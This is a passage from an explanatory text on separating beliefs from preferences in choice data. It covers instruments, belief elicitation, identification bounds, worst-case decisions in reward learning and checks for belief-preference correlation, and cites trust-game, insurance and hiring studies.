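(0.45 − 0.35) / (0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)) = 0.67.

This estimate lies between the true gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, unlike the shared-reward model's 2.5. It differs from their average of 1 because people whose beliefs change most get the most weight, and in this group those people care least about room A.

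An instrument needs only one round of choices from each person, so nobody can remember and repeat an earlier answer. Random errors in reported beliefs also average out within each group. But the information must affect choices only through the belief the analyst measured, as in within-person comparisons. The estimate is also imprecise if the information changes beliefs only a little.

In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) created an instrument by changing the event that people were forming beliefs about. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. A random process altered the amount sent back, and only the first player learned about this before deciding how much to send. This shifted what the first player expected to receive without changing who they were playing with.

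In this game, beliefs affected what people sent by about as much as an ordinary comparison between people suggests, whereas in the college study such a comparison was wrong by a factor of about eleven. An analyst therefore can't assume that a correlation that was harmless in one setting will be harmless in another.

### Several kinds of choice from each person

If each person makes several kinds of decision, some can reveal their beliefs and others their preferences. For example, we could offer person 1 a choice between a ticket that pays £5 if their next attempt to stay in A succeeds and a ticket that pays £5 with a stated probability. If person 1 is indifferent when the stated probability is 90%, they believe their attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding. The answer doesn't depend on how much they want £5 or how much they like room A, as long as £5 is worth the same to them in either room.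 Once we know their belief, we can infer the value gap from their ordinary choices.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, models people who each have a belief about which of several events will happen and a utility for each prize. Beliefs and utilities can vary in any combination. The analyst has very rich data on how often people choose each option from many different menus and which event then happens. Duraj proves that, under certain conditions on these frequencies, the analyst can recover the joint distribution of beliefs and utilities and check whether the beliefs are accurate given what people privately know.

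One of his examples concerns an employer who hires more applicants from one group than from another, although both groups are equally likely to do the job well. The employer may wrongly think that the first group is more likely to succeed, or may value its successes more. Either could produce the gap in hiring rates, so the gap alone doesn't show which is right. With sufficiently varied choices and a record of how the jobs turned out, the analyst can separate the two explanations.

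The result requires a lot of data, because it uses exact choice frequencies from a wide range of menus. It also relies on some strong assumptions. People must choose according to expected utility, the menu must not affect what they know or want, and they must be unable to influence the events. A prize must also have the same value whichever event occurs, as we assumed for the £5. An experimenter can design menus to suit these conditions, but records of everyday choices will rarely include a wide enough variety of menus.

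### Using bounds

When none of these approaches is credible, the analyst can report a range. The earlier bias formula for symmetrically spread beliefs gives the shared-reward estimate as 1 + ρk times the average gap, where ρ is the correlation and k is the ratio of the two relative spreads. For persons 1 and 2, k is 1.5 and the estimate is 2.5. If we knew k but knew only that ρ isn't negative, we could conclude that the average gap is between 2.5/(1 + 1.5) = 1, where ρ is 1, and 2.5, where ρ is 0.

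Economists have developed a more general method for a similar problem, in which the analyst doesn't know which options people considered. Someone who picks an expensive insurance policy may fear risk or may never have looked at the cheap ones, and people who fear risk may look at different policies from people who don't. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) allow any relationship between the options people consider and what they want, and assume only that everyone considers some minimum number of options.

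Suppose there are five policies and everyone considers at least three of them. Each person overlooks at most two, so they will choose one of their three favourites. For each candidate distribution of preferences, the analyst can calculate the share of people whose three favourites all fall within a given group of policies. At least that share must choose from the group, so if fewer do, the candidate is wrong. The range consists of the candidates that pass this test for every group.

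Barseghyan and colleagues applied this approach to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. They found that fairly low aversion to risk could explain the data, with at least a quarter of households almost indifferent to risk. More than three-quarters of households must have considered only some of the available deductibles. Analysts who assume that everyone considers every option may therefore have mistaken limited attention for strong aversion to risk.

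The same reasoning applies when beliefs are unmeasured. If someone's log-odds of staying in A are 0.4 and we are sure that their believed control is between 0.5 and 0.9, their gap must be between 0.89 and 1.6, however beliefs and gaps are related across people. As with the minimum number of options, the result depends on the limit we are willing to defend. If believed control could be close to zero, the gap could be arbitrarily large.

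### Acting on a range

A range can still support a decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as correct. They propose calculating the greatest loss each possible decision could cause under any reward in the set, and choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss.

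Suppose an assistant can keep a typical member of the group in room A instead of room B for a fee worth 1.5 per step, and the average gap is between 1 and 2.5. Paying loses 0.5 per step if the gap is 1, while refusing loses 1 per step if the gap is 2.5, so paying is safer. If the assistant can pay on some steps and not others, paying on two steps in three is better still, because it limits the average loss to a third of a unit per step in either case.

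Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest possible worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the decision. If the loss is tolerable, the analyst doesn't need to narrow the range. Otherwise, the analyst needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

They also show that the safest reward to report may be one that doesn't fit the data. If the only candidates were gaps of 1 and 2.5, reporting 1.75 would limit the error to 0.75, while reporting either candidate would risk an error of 1.5. But the approach ignores how plausible each candidate is, so one far-fetched reward can determine the decision. The guarantee also no longer holds if the true reward is missing from the set, for instance because the analyst wrongly ruled out a negative correlation.

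### Checking for a correlation

A few checks can show whether a correlation has distorted the result, whichever method the analyst uses. It makes sense to start with the ones that need the least new data or the fewest assumptions.

1. **Add people with unusual combinations of beliefs and traits.** A shared-reward model implies that two people with the same belief will make the same choices. Suppose we find someone who badly wants to be in room A, with a gap of 1.5, but whose believed control is only 0.4. Their log-odds of staying are 0.3, while person 2's are 0.1. About 1,600 choices from each of them in room A would be enough to detect the difference, far fewer than the 19,000 we needed when the third person fitted the usual pattern. We can't observe wants directly, so we have to look for traits that probably go with them, such as a strong concern about climate change in someone who expects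 green investments to do badly.

2. **Predict people who were left out of the fit.** Leaving people out at random isn't enough, because they will have the same correlation as everyone else. A model fitted to half of a group made up of people like persons 1 and 2 will predict the other half perfectly. It is better to leave out everyone with a certain kind of belief. If we fit the model to people with controls of 0.4 and 0.6, it predicts log-odds of 0.5 at a control of 0.8, when the true figure is 0.6.

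Leaving out a whole type of decision can be more revealing. Bellemare and colleagues used their estimates from the ultimatum game to predict what 260 other people would do in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse an offer, so beliefs about acceptance don't matter. This tests the estimated preferences almost on their own. The prediction came very close to the actual distribution of offers.

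3. **Predict what people will do after a belief is corrected.** The shared-reward model predicts that persons 1 and 2 will both stay in A 67.4% of the time once they learn that their control is 0.9. Person 1 will actually stay 66.3% of the time, which is hard to tell from the prediction, but person 2 will stay only 55.6% of the time. If we already had a precise fit, about 130 choices from person 2 would expose the error. The comparison of predicted and actual intentions among women in Mozambique was a check of this kind. The analyst should write down the prediction before giving people the information, and should include people whose beliefs are a long way from the truth.

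4. **Vary the assumed correlation until the practical conclusion changes.** With an estimated gap of 2.5 and a fee of 1.5, paying is right on average as long as 2.5/(1 + 1.5ρ) is more than 1.5, which means that ρ must be below 0.44. If preferences were three times as spread out as beliefs, instead of 1.5 times, the limit would be 0.22. The analyst then has to judge whether a correlation that large is plausible. The investor surveys suggest values of roughly 0.06 for risk tolerance and expected returns, and 0.28 for concern about climate change and the expected returns on green funds. An analyst who took those as a guide would probably pay the fee. For persons 1 and 2 the correlation is 1, and paying would cost them an average of 0.5 per step.
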